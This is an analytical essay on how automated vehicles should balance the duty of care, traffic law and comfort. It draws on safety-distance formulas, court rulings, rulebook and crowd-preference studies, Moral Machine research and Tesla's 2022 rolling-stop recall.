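Suppose a delivery truck has stopped in the car's lane on a two-way street with a double yellow line. Most human drivers would check for oncoming traffic and go around it. The automated car can stop behind the truck, so no collision is imminent and principle 1 does not apply. Whether the car may cross the line then depends on the wording of the rule about it.

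In D'Amato and colleagues' example, the code bans crossing into the opposing lanes except to avoid a hazard or obstruction. "Obstruction" needs interpretation, so principle 2B applies. The car may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and pass it when that is reasonably safe. The car has to tell a parked vehicle from one waiting in traffic, and D'Amato and colleagues would let it ask a human for help with such questions. If the state's code had no exception for obstructions, principle 2A would require the car to wait behind the parked vehicle until the driver came back. They concede that strict compliance can reduce mobility.

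Waymo's raters would probably also prefer waiting to an unlawful pass, but only by a point.

In an emergency such as the fallen cyclist, the car needs to know how much distance to keep, so D'Amato and colleagues draw three nested regions around the car. When another road user enters the outermost region, the car may have to brake hard enough to make the ride uncomfortable. The middle region, the duty of care envelope, marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care. The innermost, the collision envelope, is the car's own outline plus a margin for uncertainty about where things are.

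In ordinary driving, the car keeps everyone outside the first two regions and obeys the traffic code. If it has to give something up, it gives up comfort first. If another driver cuts in too close but no collision is likely, the car restores the gap within a reasonable time, without speeding or crossing a line. It can consider breaking a rule only when it predicts that something will enter the collision envelope.

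Say the car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour) on a dry road when a cyclist falls in front of it. The car takes half a second to respond and can then brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs about 22 metres to stop. If the cyclist is 30 metres ahead, the car brakes in its lane. Crossing the double line would be unlawful, because the car can lawfully avoid the collision by braking.

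If the cyclist is only 20 metres ahead and the car only brakes, it would still hit him at 5 metres per second. A hard swerve in the same distance could move the car about two metres sideways, which might be enough to miss him. If nobody is in the oncoming lane, all four conditions hold and the car may cross the line, provided it can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state by the end of the manoeuvre.

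If there is another car in the oncoming lane and the swerve would bring it inside the duty of care envelope, the principles forbid the swerve. The automated car stays in its lane, brakes and steers as hard as it can, and hits the cyclist. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that drivers expect one another not to draw people who follow the rules into a crash that somebody else began. He also doubts that any car could reliably calculate which of two collisions would do less harm.

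That is a reasonable position when the alternative is a head-on crash, but it is harder to accept when the oncoming driver would only have to brake sharply. Many people would think that a careful driver should make a stranger brake to avoid running someone over, and Florida's balance of harms might well excuse doing so. The size of the envelope determines how often the principles would prevent it.

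### From "reasonable and prudent" to metres

The best-known attempt to calculate such distances is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care. It turns five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is poor, into conditions that a computer can check.

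For one car following another, RSS assumes a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as anyone should expect. During its response time ρ the rear car is still accelerating, at a rate a. Only then does it brake, at a modest rate b. If B is the front car's hardest braking, and the rear and front cars start at speeds v and w, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if that comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance in which the front car stops.

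In this example, two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour. The response time is 1 second, the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, and the braking rates are 4 metres per second squared for the rear car and 8 for the front. The gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, compared with 40 metres under the two-second rule. Different assumptions would change the result a good deal.

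| Assumption changed | Safe gap in metres |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| Rear car responds in 0.5 s | 40.4 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 81.5 |

These parameters are illustrative, and none is law. The Uniform Vehicle Code leaves the following distance in metres to drivers, police and juries. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, because they determine what a driver may assume about other people. The clearest case is the front car's braking, since a driver behind it cannot know how good its brakes are. A high value for B protects against harder stops but makes traffic sluggish, and if drivers had to assume the car ahead could stop dead, they could not follow it normally. Until a regulator sets the values, each developer must choose its own, and a jury may disagree with them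 after a crash.

A computer-checked proof cannot settle the choice. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally models RSS in KeYmaera X, a program for proving facts about moving systems, and proves that the lengthwise rule prevents collisions. The proof holds for cars that behave as the model assumes, but it does not establish whether a reasonable driver would make the same assumptions.

D'Amato and colleagues think the RSS distance is considerably greater than the law requires, because it is meant to guarantee that no collision happens. Florida law partly supports this. Courts there presume that the rear driver in a rear-end collision was negligent, but under *Tozier v. Jarvis* (1985) an unexpected stop by the car in front can rebut the presumption. The RSS distance is long enough for the rear car to avoid a collision even when the car in front stops unexpectedly.

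A gap larger than the legal duty requires can do harm in the case of the cyclist. RSS has a second formula, for cars approaching each other, which adds up the distances that both would need to respond and stop. For two cars at 15 metres per second, with the earlier response time and with acceleration and braking of 4 metres per second squared, it gives about 104 metres. Suppose an oncoming car is 90 metres away and the automated car needs two seconds to get round the cyclist and back into its lane. The cars would close by about 60 metres in that time, so the swerve would succeed. A duty of care envelope of 104 metres would forbid the swerve, and the car would hit the cyclist. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an envelope that is too cautious removes ways of escaping a collision.

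### Is existing law enough?

D'Amato and colleagues say developers need only translate the principles into engineering requirements, "with no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate". This is largely convincing for emergencies. Courts have long considered cases of drivers who broke a rule to avoid a crash, and their tests for necessity are similar enough across states that a car that meets all four conditions should rarely be in legal trouble.

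The claim is weaker for everyday driving, partly for a reason that D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge. Most traffic violations go unnoticed. Some lead to a ticket or a crash, fewer to a trial, and fewer still to an appeal about what the rule means. Many rules have therefore never had an authoritative interpretation, and an appeal court's interpretation in one state does not bind other states. Useful cases are most likely to be found in populous states and for common events such as rear-end collisions.

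The Texas lane rule is a good test of this. The legislature enacted it in 1947, and the state's highest criminal court first interpreted it in 2016, in *Leming*. The statute requires a driver to stay in a single lane as nearly as practical "and" not to leave it unless doing so is safe. Four judges in *Leming* read these as separate duties, which would make drifting without a purpose an offence even on an empty road.

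In November 2022, after D'Amato and colleagues had published, the same court took the opposite view by six votes to three. The case concerned a rented truck whose rear tyre rode on a lane line for a few seconds at about one in the morning, with no one nearby. Judge Newell (2022), in *The State of Texas v. Sheila Jo Hardin*, held that leaving the lane is an offence only when it is unsafe. Presiding Judge Keller (2022), dissenting, objected that a car could now straddle two lanes for ten minutes, as long as it did so safely. A judge on the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals (2024) later called the decision "both wrong and highly problematic". Abbott (2024), writing for Texas prosecutors in *Straightening out the FTMSL statute*, described the lane rule as the most difficult statute to interpret.

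This weakens the principles less than one might expect. A safe swerve round a cyclist is lawful on either reading, and a car that leaves its lane only for a good reason, and only when it is safe, satisfies both. Developers can often handle an unclear rule by designing for the strictest plausible reading, though this reduces mobility. They cannot do the same with following distance, because no reading of "reasonable and prudent" gives a number and a very large gap creates its own problems. If the remedy for a pointless rule is to persuade regulators, then some of what D'Amato and colleagues want does require new law.

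### Turning the traffic code into software

Researchers have tried to write traffic law in a form that computers can apply since at least 1991, when den Haan and Breuker built a prototype for the new Dutch traffic code. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys the field and describes one approach, which is to rewrite the legal text in structured English and then as true-or-false logic, and have lawyers check that the result still matches the intent. The US Federal Highway Administration began work on a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles in 2021. Encoding a whole traffic code by hand is laborious, so researchers usually start with a small part, such as the rules for motorways.

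The Texas lane rule shows that encoding traffic law takes interpretation as well as labour. A programmer must decide what "and" means before writing the rule in logic. Under the *Leming* reading, a driver commits an offence by failing either duty. Under *Hardin*, a driver who leaves the lane commits an offence only if the movement is unsafe. A programmer who had encoded the *Leming* reading would have had to replace it in November 2022, although the statute's wording had not changed.

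Language models may reduce the labour. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and sorted road situations into 227 categories, such as a T-intersection. For each category, they trained an anchor, a short piece of input that helps a small language model judge whether a provision applies there. On the road, the system identifies the situation from the car's sensors, looks up the relevant provisions, and works out what the car must and must not do. Jian and colleagues have also run the system in a car to monitor compliance in real time.

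Without the anchors, the language model found 96% of the categories that applied to a provision, but only 19% of its matches were correct. It tended to link any provision that mentioned traffic lights to intersections and crosswalks, whether or not the text did. With the anchors, it still found 95% of the applicable categories, and 76% of its matches were correct. About a quarter of the matches were still wrong, and a car that follows inapplicable rules may brake or wait unnecessarily.

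The quality of the final driving requirements is harder to judge. Jian and colleagues scored them by how closely their words and meaning matched requirements written by people. A requirement that wrongly omits "not" could still score well, because it shares nearly all its words with the correct one. They reduced that risk by evaluating prohibitions and positive duties separately, but a high score would still not show that a car following the requirements drives lawfully.

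*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) presents a more formal, four-stage method for translating traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. A developer can inspect a Prolog rule and trace why the program applied it, which is difficult with a language model's answer. Either method can encode only the rules in its source text. The duty to creep past the tall hedge comes largely from the general requirement of reasonable care, and someone still has to decide how slowly the car should creep.

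## Crowd preferences compared with ranked road rules

The Ford and Stanford principles rank a driver's duties, with care for other road users above the traffic code and the code above comfort. Researchers can test whether ordinary people would rank driving the same way. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, built 92 traffic scenarios for the self-driving car company Motional and simulated a car driving through each one in several ways. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 65 raters watched pairs of videos of the same scenario and picked the one with the more reasonable driving. Each rater had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test on easy pairs. They gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs, or roughly 24 per pair.

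The word "reasonable" makes the question more like the one a juror answers, though no judge explained the word's legal meaning to the raters. They also had no scoring sheet like the one Waymo gives its trained raters.

Helou and colleagues combined the answers into one verdict per pair of videos, using the same kind of formula that turns choices into rewards. The median rater agreed with the verdict 84.1% of the time. The crowd often has a clear view of which driving is more reasonable, but by no means always. In 763 pairs more than 90% of raters chose the same video, while in 180 pairs the split was 60 to 40 or closer.

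### How a rulebook ranks trajectories

The ranking Helou and colleagues tested was a rulebook, a format from the self-driving company nuTonomy. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that scores a trajectory zero if it complies and higher the worse it breaks the rule. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority, which can leave some rules unranked against each other. Of two trajectories, the better is the one whose highest-priority broken rule ranks lower. If that rule is the same for both, the better trajectory is the one that breaks it less.

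*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) also reduces a trajectory's breaches to a single number, the error value. Each rule has a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, and the error value is the sum of the weights of the rules the trajectory breaks. Here is a rulebook with four rules, the last two of equal rank.

| Rule | Rules below it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
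| Do not collide | 3 | 8 |
| Keep to the correct side of the road | 2 | 4 |
| Keep clear of vehicles on the left | 0 | 1 |
| Keep clear of vehicles on the right | 0 | 1 |

If a cyclist falls in front of the car, hitting him has an error value of 8. Swerving over the centre line and passing too close to a vehicle on the left has a value of 4 + 1 = 5, so the swerve is better. Breaking all three lower rules adds up to only 6, so lesser breaches can never outweigh a collision. If the swerve would hit an oncoming car, its value is at least 8 + 4 = 12, and the self-driving car should brake in its lane.

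The error value depends on which rules a trajectory breaks but not on how badly it breaks them, so a scrape and a fatal crash each add 8. Chang and colleagues use this value to grade driving software in simulation. When they compare their ranking with people's choices, they also consider how badly a trajectory breaks each rule.

### How often the crowd agrees with a ranking

Motional's experts wrote a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the raters' answers. It left 118 pairs unranked, mostly because the car passed too close to something on the left in one video and on the right in the other. Helou and colleagues ranked those pairs with a decision tree, a short series of learned yes-or-no questions. They also trained several models to predict the raters' answers from how badly the car broke each rule. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

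Chang and colleagues later tried a different rulebook on the same data. They sorted 19 rules into groups and ranked the groups, which is easier than ranking every rule against every other. Safety-critical rules rank highest, followed by rules about keeping to the road and the correct side, safety margins, predictability to other road users, and precautions against possible future risks. The researchers left the two lowest groups, progress and comfort, out of this test.

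| Method | Matches the crowd's verdict |
|---|---|
| Motional's rulebook, on the pairs it ranks | 78.9% |
| Motional's rulebook with a decision tree for the rest | 78.4% |
| Chang and colleagues' fixed ranking | 80.9% |
| The same ranking with tuned distances and thresholds | 81.8% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |
| Median individual rater | 84.1% |
| Chang and colleagues' ranking, tuned to each scenario | 86.0% |

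The fixed ranking does about as well as the random forest, since the gap of 1.4 points is smaller than the margin on either figure. That is a good result for a list of priorities a regulator could read. The 86% is less impressive than it looks because Chang and colleagues chose each scenario's ranking to fit the raters' answers for that scenario, so it doesn't show how well the rankings would predict answers in a new one. With safety fixed at the top, there are 24 ways to order the other four groups and only about 18 pairs per scenario on average, so picking the best-fitting order would produce some improvement by chance.

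Differences between raters only partly explain the remaining disagreement, though Chang and colleagues attribute much of it to them. A single rater may often be in the minority, but a good enough ranking could still match the majority every time. Helou and colleagues break down the results for Motional's rulebook by how strongly the raters agreed. Where more than nine in ten agreed, the rulebook with its decision tree still gave the opposite answer in about 13% of pairs. Disagreement among raters can't explain these roughly 100 pairs, which make up more than a quarter of the rulebook's errors.

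Some of those errors come from the rulebook's strict order of priority. In one pair, the car either passes much too close to a vehicle on its right or strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranks straying onto the wrong side as worse, however slight the breach, but all 14 raters preferred it to the close pass. A court applying Hand's formula might well agree with the raters if the opposite lane was clear and the extra room lowered the risk of a collision.

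Other disagreements come from how the rules are defined. In another pair, the car passes pedestrians on the road more closely but much more slowly in one video than in the other. The rulebook ranked the fast pass higher because it left more room, while 33 of 34 raters chose the slow one. Helou and colleagues concluded that the required distance should grow more steeply with speed. Chang and colleagues found that the definition of "the correct side" matters too. Requiring only the car's centre, rather than the whole car, to be on the correct side changes the ranking in 69 pairs and lowers its agreement with the crowd by two points. Texas judges faced a similar problem when they argued over a truck's tyre on a lane line.

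The clearest case of raters rejecting a manoeuvre that the fixed ranking favoured is a scenario in which several pedestrians come close to the car. Chang and colleagues' ranking puts safety margins above predictability, so it favours evasive moves such as a lane change, which leaves the pedestrians more room. Most raters wanted the car to keep its course rather than move abruptly. Chang and colleagues attribute this preference to responsibility, since the pedestrians had closed the gap themselves, and suggest that rulebooks should distinguish breaches the car causes from breaches others cause.

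That explanation is plausible, but the raters gave no reasons, and they may have thought the lane change was dangerous. The difference matters in law because a driver may reasonably refuse to swerve if swerving would endanger someone else, but she still owes the pedestrians due care even though they walked too close. A careful driver might also slow down without changing lanes.

None of the percentages in the table measures agreement with the law. Motional's scenarios contain no stop signs or traffic lights, so they provide no evidence about rolling stops. Its 14 rules also differ from the traffic code. One counts every lane change as a breach, including lawful ones, and the speed limit ranks near the bottom. Helou and colleagues noticed from the raters' answers that the experts had left out any rule about giving way to pedestrians at a crosswalk.

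Raters can also agree with the rulebook on something unlawful. In one pair of videos, the car hits a pedestrian in one and another vehicle in the other. The rulebook ranks hitting the pedestrian as worse, and 29 of 34 raters agreed. But the Ford and Stanford principles would forbid hitting the other vehicle if the car had to swerve into a driver who had done nothing wrong.

The random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian as the more reasonable choice in that pair, although the raters it learned from had said the opposite. It still scored higher overall than the rulebook, so a developer who chose between them by accuracy alone would pick the model that makes the worse mistake.

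### Fixing the rules and learning the rest

One way to prevent such mistakes is to keep certain rules out of the learning process. *HAVA* (Varys, Sobey and colleagues, 2025) divides a car's standards into safety and legal rules, which engineers write down, and social norms, which a model learns from recorded driving. The car may never take an action the written rules forbid. It may depart from the social norms, but it loses reward when it does.

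The penalty works through a number between 0 and 1 that Varys and colleagues call the car's reputation, w. At each step the method measures how far the chosen speed is from the nearest speed that the rules allow, and from the nearest that the norms allow. Each distance d becomes a score, max(0, 1 − d/τ), where τ is the tolerance, and δ is the lower of the two scores. The new reputation is

min(w + α(e^w − 1) + 0.001, δ).

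A serious breach therefore immediately reduces the reputation to zero, and good behaviour restores it slowly, at a rate that α controls. The car keeps only the fraction w of any reward for making progress, so for some time after a breach it gains less reward by speeding through a junction.

Varys and colleagues tested this in a traffic simulator, at a junction where the car had to give way to a vehicle from the north. They set the tolerance at 1 km/h and chose α so that a full recovery took 4.5 seconds (45 steps of 0.1 seconds).

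| What the car followed | Time to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules only | About 15 s | Lawful, but accelerated very abruptly to avoid having to wait |
| Learned norms only | About 16 s | Exceeded the speed limit and crossed without giving way |
| Both | About 22.5 s | Close to the example drivers, who took 21.7 to 22.5 s |

The car with only written rules resembles the one that stops at the sign and then speeds past the hedge. The car with only learned norms picked up speeding from the example drivers, who sometimes broke the limit. Those drivers stopped for the other vehicle, but the car ignored it because the reward for crossing quickly outweighed the loss of reputation and nothing marked giving way as compulsory.

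The example drivers were simulated too, by a standard traffic model with varied speeds and accelerations. The experiment shows that the method can combine two sources of standards, but it provides no evidence about what people accept on a real road. Engineers must also write exceptions into HAVA's fixed rules. A ranked rulebook lets the car cross a double line to avoid a collision because the rule against collisions ranks higher. HAVA would allow that only if the engineers had listed it as a permitted action.

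### What raters believe about the car

Preferences learned from raters also depend on what the raters think the car can do. A fast pass along a cliff road is fine for an excellent driver and reckless for a poor one. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether raters take this into account. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training on raters' choices.)

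The researchers recruited 259 people and randomly divided them into three groups. The first group watched a video of the car driving well and overtaking a slower car, the second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips from CARLA, a driving simulator. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one on the same route, both legal. The researchers dropped participants who failed attention checks and evened out the groups, which left 46 people in each.

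Participants who had seen the crashes chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crashes was 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident about, so it provides little evidence about hesitant raters.

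Raters are sensible to consider the car's ability. A driver with weak brakes should leave a longer gap, and a jury would expect her to. But raters can be wrong about that ability. If a developer shows them only polished demonstrations, they may prefer faster driving than the car can manage safely. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the car's current driving, including failures.

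### Crash dilemmas

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study of what people want from self-driving cars. Visitors to a website considered dilemmas in which a crash was unavoidable and chose whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Each session had 13 dilemmas. The researchers varied nine factors across them: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car swerved or stayed on course. The site gathered almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

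The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. MIT News reports that the preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of "eastern" countries, including many in Asia. According to Inside Science, people in developed countries with strong laws and institutions spared jaywalkers less often. A driver, however, owes a duty of care to jaywalkers too.

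Germany had already rejected part of this ranking. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), published by the German transport ministry (BMVI), contains 20 guidelines from a commission that the transport minister appointed in 2016. The guidelines put protecting human life before protecting property. According to iMOVE Australia's summary, they also forbid a car in an unavoidable accident to distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. This rules out one of the three strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data, the one for sparing the young, as well as any preference based on sex or fitness. A carmaker that programmed its cars to spare the young would breach the guidelines even if millions of people had voted for that preference.

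The Moral Machine recorded preferences without training a car on them. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried such training on a small scale. They wrote 200 scenarios in which braking cannot prevent a crash and gave each to a model as 40 numbers, such as speed and the number of pedestrians in each path. The model could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The right choice by a utilitarian standard was whichever caused the fewest pedestrian casualties.

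Raters saw pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethically appropriate. A reward model trained on their answers supplied 70% of an agent's training signal. The agent made the utilitarian choice in only 42.5% of test scenarios. In about half, it chose self-sacrifice, which Mbrice and colleagues say the raters had favoured. Without the human feedback, the agent's rate of utilitarian choices peaked at 90.3%.

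Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the agent learned ethics as people live it, but the evidence is thin. There were only two raters, both from a college population, and the researchers say the finding is about those two people. The agent also never swerved left, although that was the utilitarian choice in half of the scenarios. It is hard to think of a moral intuition that would rule out swerving left but not right. A program that always swerved left would have made the utilitarian choice about 50% of the time, more often than the trained agent did. The researchers also report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the answers. The raters may well have admired self-sacrifice, but the experiment can't show whether the agent's behavior came from their values or from a failure of training.

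### Objections to crowdsourced ethics

Critics say crash dilemmas misrepresent the decisions a car has to make. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of how these debates shape expectations, notes that Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios identify every character and predict every death with certainty. A real car has to act on a blurry image of what is ahead, with several outcomes possible. The legal question is also usually about what the car did earlier. After a crash that the car could no longer avoid, a jury would want to know why it had been going too fast to stop.

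People's answers also change when they are at risk themselves. Mbrice and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, which found that people favour saving the greater number in the abstract but resist it when they or their families are in the car. A developer could therefore get different instructions from the public than from its customers.

Because the Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part, their answers may not represent the wider public, however many there are. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* repeats a general warning against using large but unvetted datasets to hype results. Even in a perfectly representative sample, the majority could be wrong. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* compares several moral theories with the answers of 51,122 people who completed all 13 dilemmas. It leaves out gender, fitness and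 social status because none of those theories treats them as relevant, so none would justify a crowd's preference for sparing fitter people.

Defenders reply that nobody should build a car directly from such surveys. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compares virtual reality with written questions, says that the studies can inform the debate and show where intuition conflicts with moral theory or regulation, but are not a blueprint. That is a fair defence of the Moral Machine, whose results conflict with the German guidelines. However, the same passage adds that the findings can supply starting values for formal decision models, which is closer to using them as a blueprint.

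Others want to combine lay people's intuitions with expert judgment, which *Goodness behind a wheel* calls a "hybrid" approach. Rulebooks already make this possible for ordinary driving. Censi and colleagues would have national regulation set the rules' order of priority after public debate, and let developers learn details from data, such as how much room to leave when passing an obstacle. Safety rules stay at the top, so even bad data cannot override them. The raters who preferred the slow pass could help set the distance from a pedestrian, but their votes could not put the speed of the trip above the pedestrian's safety.

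## Tesla's rolling stops and the 2022 recall

In October 2020 Tesla released Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets while the driver supervises. Its "rolling stop" function let a car go through an all-way stop without halting if conditions set by Tesla's engineers were met. Drivers had to opt in by choosing a mode that Tesla called "Assertive".

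Tesla met the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), on January 10 and January 19, 2022, to discuss the rolling-stop function. On January 20, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars. It switched the function off with an over-the-air update, so owners did not have to take their cars anywhere. Tesla knew of no crash, injury or death connected with rolling stops.

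### Seven conditions for a rolling stop

Manufacturers have to describe the defect when they notify NHTSA of a recall. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists everything that had to be true before a car would roll:

- The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
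- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility on the approach was sufficient.
- Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. If all seven held, it went through at between 0.1 and 5.6 mph.

Every condition except the driver's consent makes a collision less likely or less harmful. At an all-way stop, the cross traffic has to halt too. A car doing 5.6 mph needs only about 1.6 metres to stop, if it responds in half a second and brakes hard. The low speed limits reduce the harm if another driver ignores the sign. The visibility condition should make the car halt at the junction with the tall hedge but let it roll through an open suburban corner. Tesla's engineers had in effect tried to define a safe rolling stop, and their list covers most of what a careful driver would want to know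 before attempting one.

The list has weaknesses, though. Two of the conditions depend on what the car detects, so if the cameras miss a cyclist, the condition is met even though rolling through would be dangerous. The condition about cars covers only moving ones, so read literally, it would let a Tesla roll while another car waited at its own stop sign, even if that driver was about to set off. Tesla also didn't define "relevant" or "sufficient" in the report, though the conditions depend heavily on both words.

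### Illegality or unreasonable risk?

State traffic codes require a full stop at a stop sign even when no one is coming. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a roundup on an Arizona cycling-law site, finds "no wiggle room" in that state's rule. It contrasts this with the yield-sign rule, which requires drivers to slow to a reasonable speed and give way. The driver of a Tesla that rolled through a stop sign was therefore breaking the traffic code.

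NHTSA does not enforce state traffic codes. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, the agency noted that federal law bans the sale of vehicles with "defects posing unreasonable risks to safety", including "intentional design choices that are unsafe". Tesla had designed the cars to make rolling stops, so nothing had malfunctioned, but a design choice can still be a defect if the risk is unreasonable.

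The recall documents give risk as the reason for the recall. NHTSA's *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), the letter acknowledging the recall, states that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. Tesla's report describes the safety risk in much the same way. Neither document mentions traffic law, though Reuters pointed out that the function appeared to violate state laws.

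But neither document estimates the risk or explains why the seven conditions didn't make it reasonable. NHTSA's sentence would apply equally to a car that drove through a stop sign at 40 mph. The agency may have found a particular fault in the conditions, or it may have assumed that skipping a legally required stop is always unreasonably risky. In the second case, illegality would have been important evidence of risk. Tesla's account of the two meetings doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it says only that they covered the function and its "operating parameters".

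### How often people stop fully

For *Compliance with Legal Regulations* (1968), Feest watched drivers at stop signs in California, where the state's driving pamphlet called for a "full stop". With no cross traffic, about 15% stopped fully, 58% rolled through at 2 to 10 mph, and 22% rolled through at 10 to 20 mph. *Stop Sign Compliance* collects this result and several later ones.

| Observations | Drivers who stopped fully |
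|---|---|
| California, published 1968 | About 15% |
| Study by McKelvie, published 1986 | 24% |
| Gwinnett County, Georgia, 1997 | 7% |
| Four residential junctions over 17 years, published by Trinkaus in 1997 | Fell from 37% to 1% |
| Portland, Oregon, 2006–2007 | 22% |
| Study by Lebbon and colleagues, published 2007 | 5% |

The rates are not strictly comparable. McKelvie counted a stop as complete only if the car stood still for two seconds, which is longer than the law requires. Trinkaus watched junctions where the stop signs were meant to slow traffic, and drivers tend to ignore signs that seem to serve no other purpose.

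Other counts show more full stops, but still a lot of rolling. NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five intersections. About 24% stopped fully, nearly 71% rolled, and 5.5% did not stop at all. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study*, which the cycling group carried out with a traffic-camera company, found that nearly half of drivers treated stop signs as yield signs. In Federal Highway Administration slides on 411 crossings, half the drivers never stopped fully, and 18% never dropped below 6 mph, which is faster than Tesla's limit of 5.6 mph.

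A model trained to imitate these drivers would learn to roll through stop signs, though not everywhere. In Mounce's 1981 study of 66 intersections, which the Arizona roundup also describes, drivers broke the rule less often where the main road was busy and more often where they had a clear view along it. A good imitation would follow the same pattern, which roughly matches Tesla's conditions about traffic and visibility. It would also copy the drivers' mistakes in judging when the road is clear.

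Some researchers have still recommended imitating human drivers to some degree. *Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles* measured how drivers in Los Angeles slowed, stopped and set off, and found clear evidence of "California rolls". It suggests that automated cars could use such data to behave more like human drivers, for instance to avoid being hit from behind. The data would also help them anticipate rolling stops by other cars, which is useful even to a car that always stops.

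The alternative is to train the model on demonstrations that obey the rule. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tried this with two existing driving models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive. The researchers rebuilt real intersections as 3D scenes and inserted a stop sign or a line where there was none. A simple rule-based program then drove through the scenes, stopping half a metre before the line, and the models learned to copy it.

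To count as a stop, a model's plan had to include a full second in which the car moved less than 5 centimetres per half-second. A rolling stop can get full marks on Waymo's Rater Feedback Score. AutoVLA planned a stop in 10% of tests before the training and 90% after it. ReCogDrive's rate rose from 0% to 67%. The test covered only ten approaches at two intersections. The researchers had also added some of the signs themselves, so the low starting figures are weak evidence that the models had learned rolling stops from people.

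ReCogDrive learned to halt at the line without learning to give way more often, which is a reason not to equate stopping with care. In scenes with cross traffic, Luo and colleagues also checked whether a car at the line would wait for the other vehicles to clear. ReCogDrive planned to wait in about 59% of tests, both before and after the training, though its plans after training didn't hit the other vehicles.

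### Are two seconds worth the risk?

Hand's formula compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose a full stop takes two seconds longer than a rolling stop, and the driver's time is worth $20 an hour. The burden of a full stop is then about 1.1 cents. If a collision does $100,000 of harm, a full stop is worthwhile when rolling would add more than about 1.1 collisions per 10 million stops.

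These inputs are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on the size of the loss. At 5.6 mph a Tesla would usually do less than $100,000 of harm to another car, but the loss could be greater if it knocked down a cyclist or if another driver ran the opposing sign and hit it at 30 mph.

If each of the 53,822 recalled cars rolled through four stops a day, their drivers would save a total of about 44,000 hours a year, worth about $870,000. Nine extra collisions a year, at $100,000 each, would cost more than that.

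Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians. But according to the recall report, the function allowed speeds of up to 5.6 mph, at which a car has nearly eight times as much kinetic energy as at 2 mph. Tesla also formally told owners in its letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that it had decided that a safety-related defect existed.

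The absence of known crashes supports Musk less than it seems to. By a standard rule of thumb, if something has not happened in n attempts, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out an added risk of 1.1 in 10 million would therefore take about 27 million rolling stops without a crash, or 500 for every recalled car. But most of these cars had been running the software for only a few months. Insurance Journal reports that the number of cars with Full Self-Driving (Beta) rose from a few thousand at the end of September 2021 to nearly 60,000 by January, and only drivers who opted in could have used the function.

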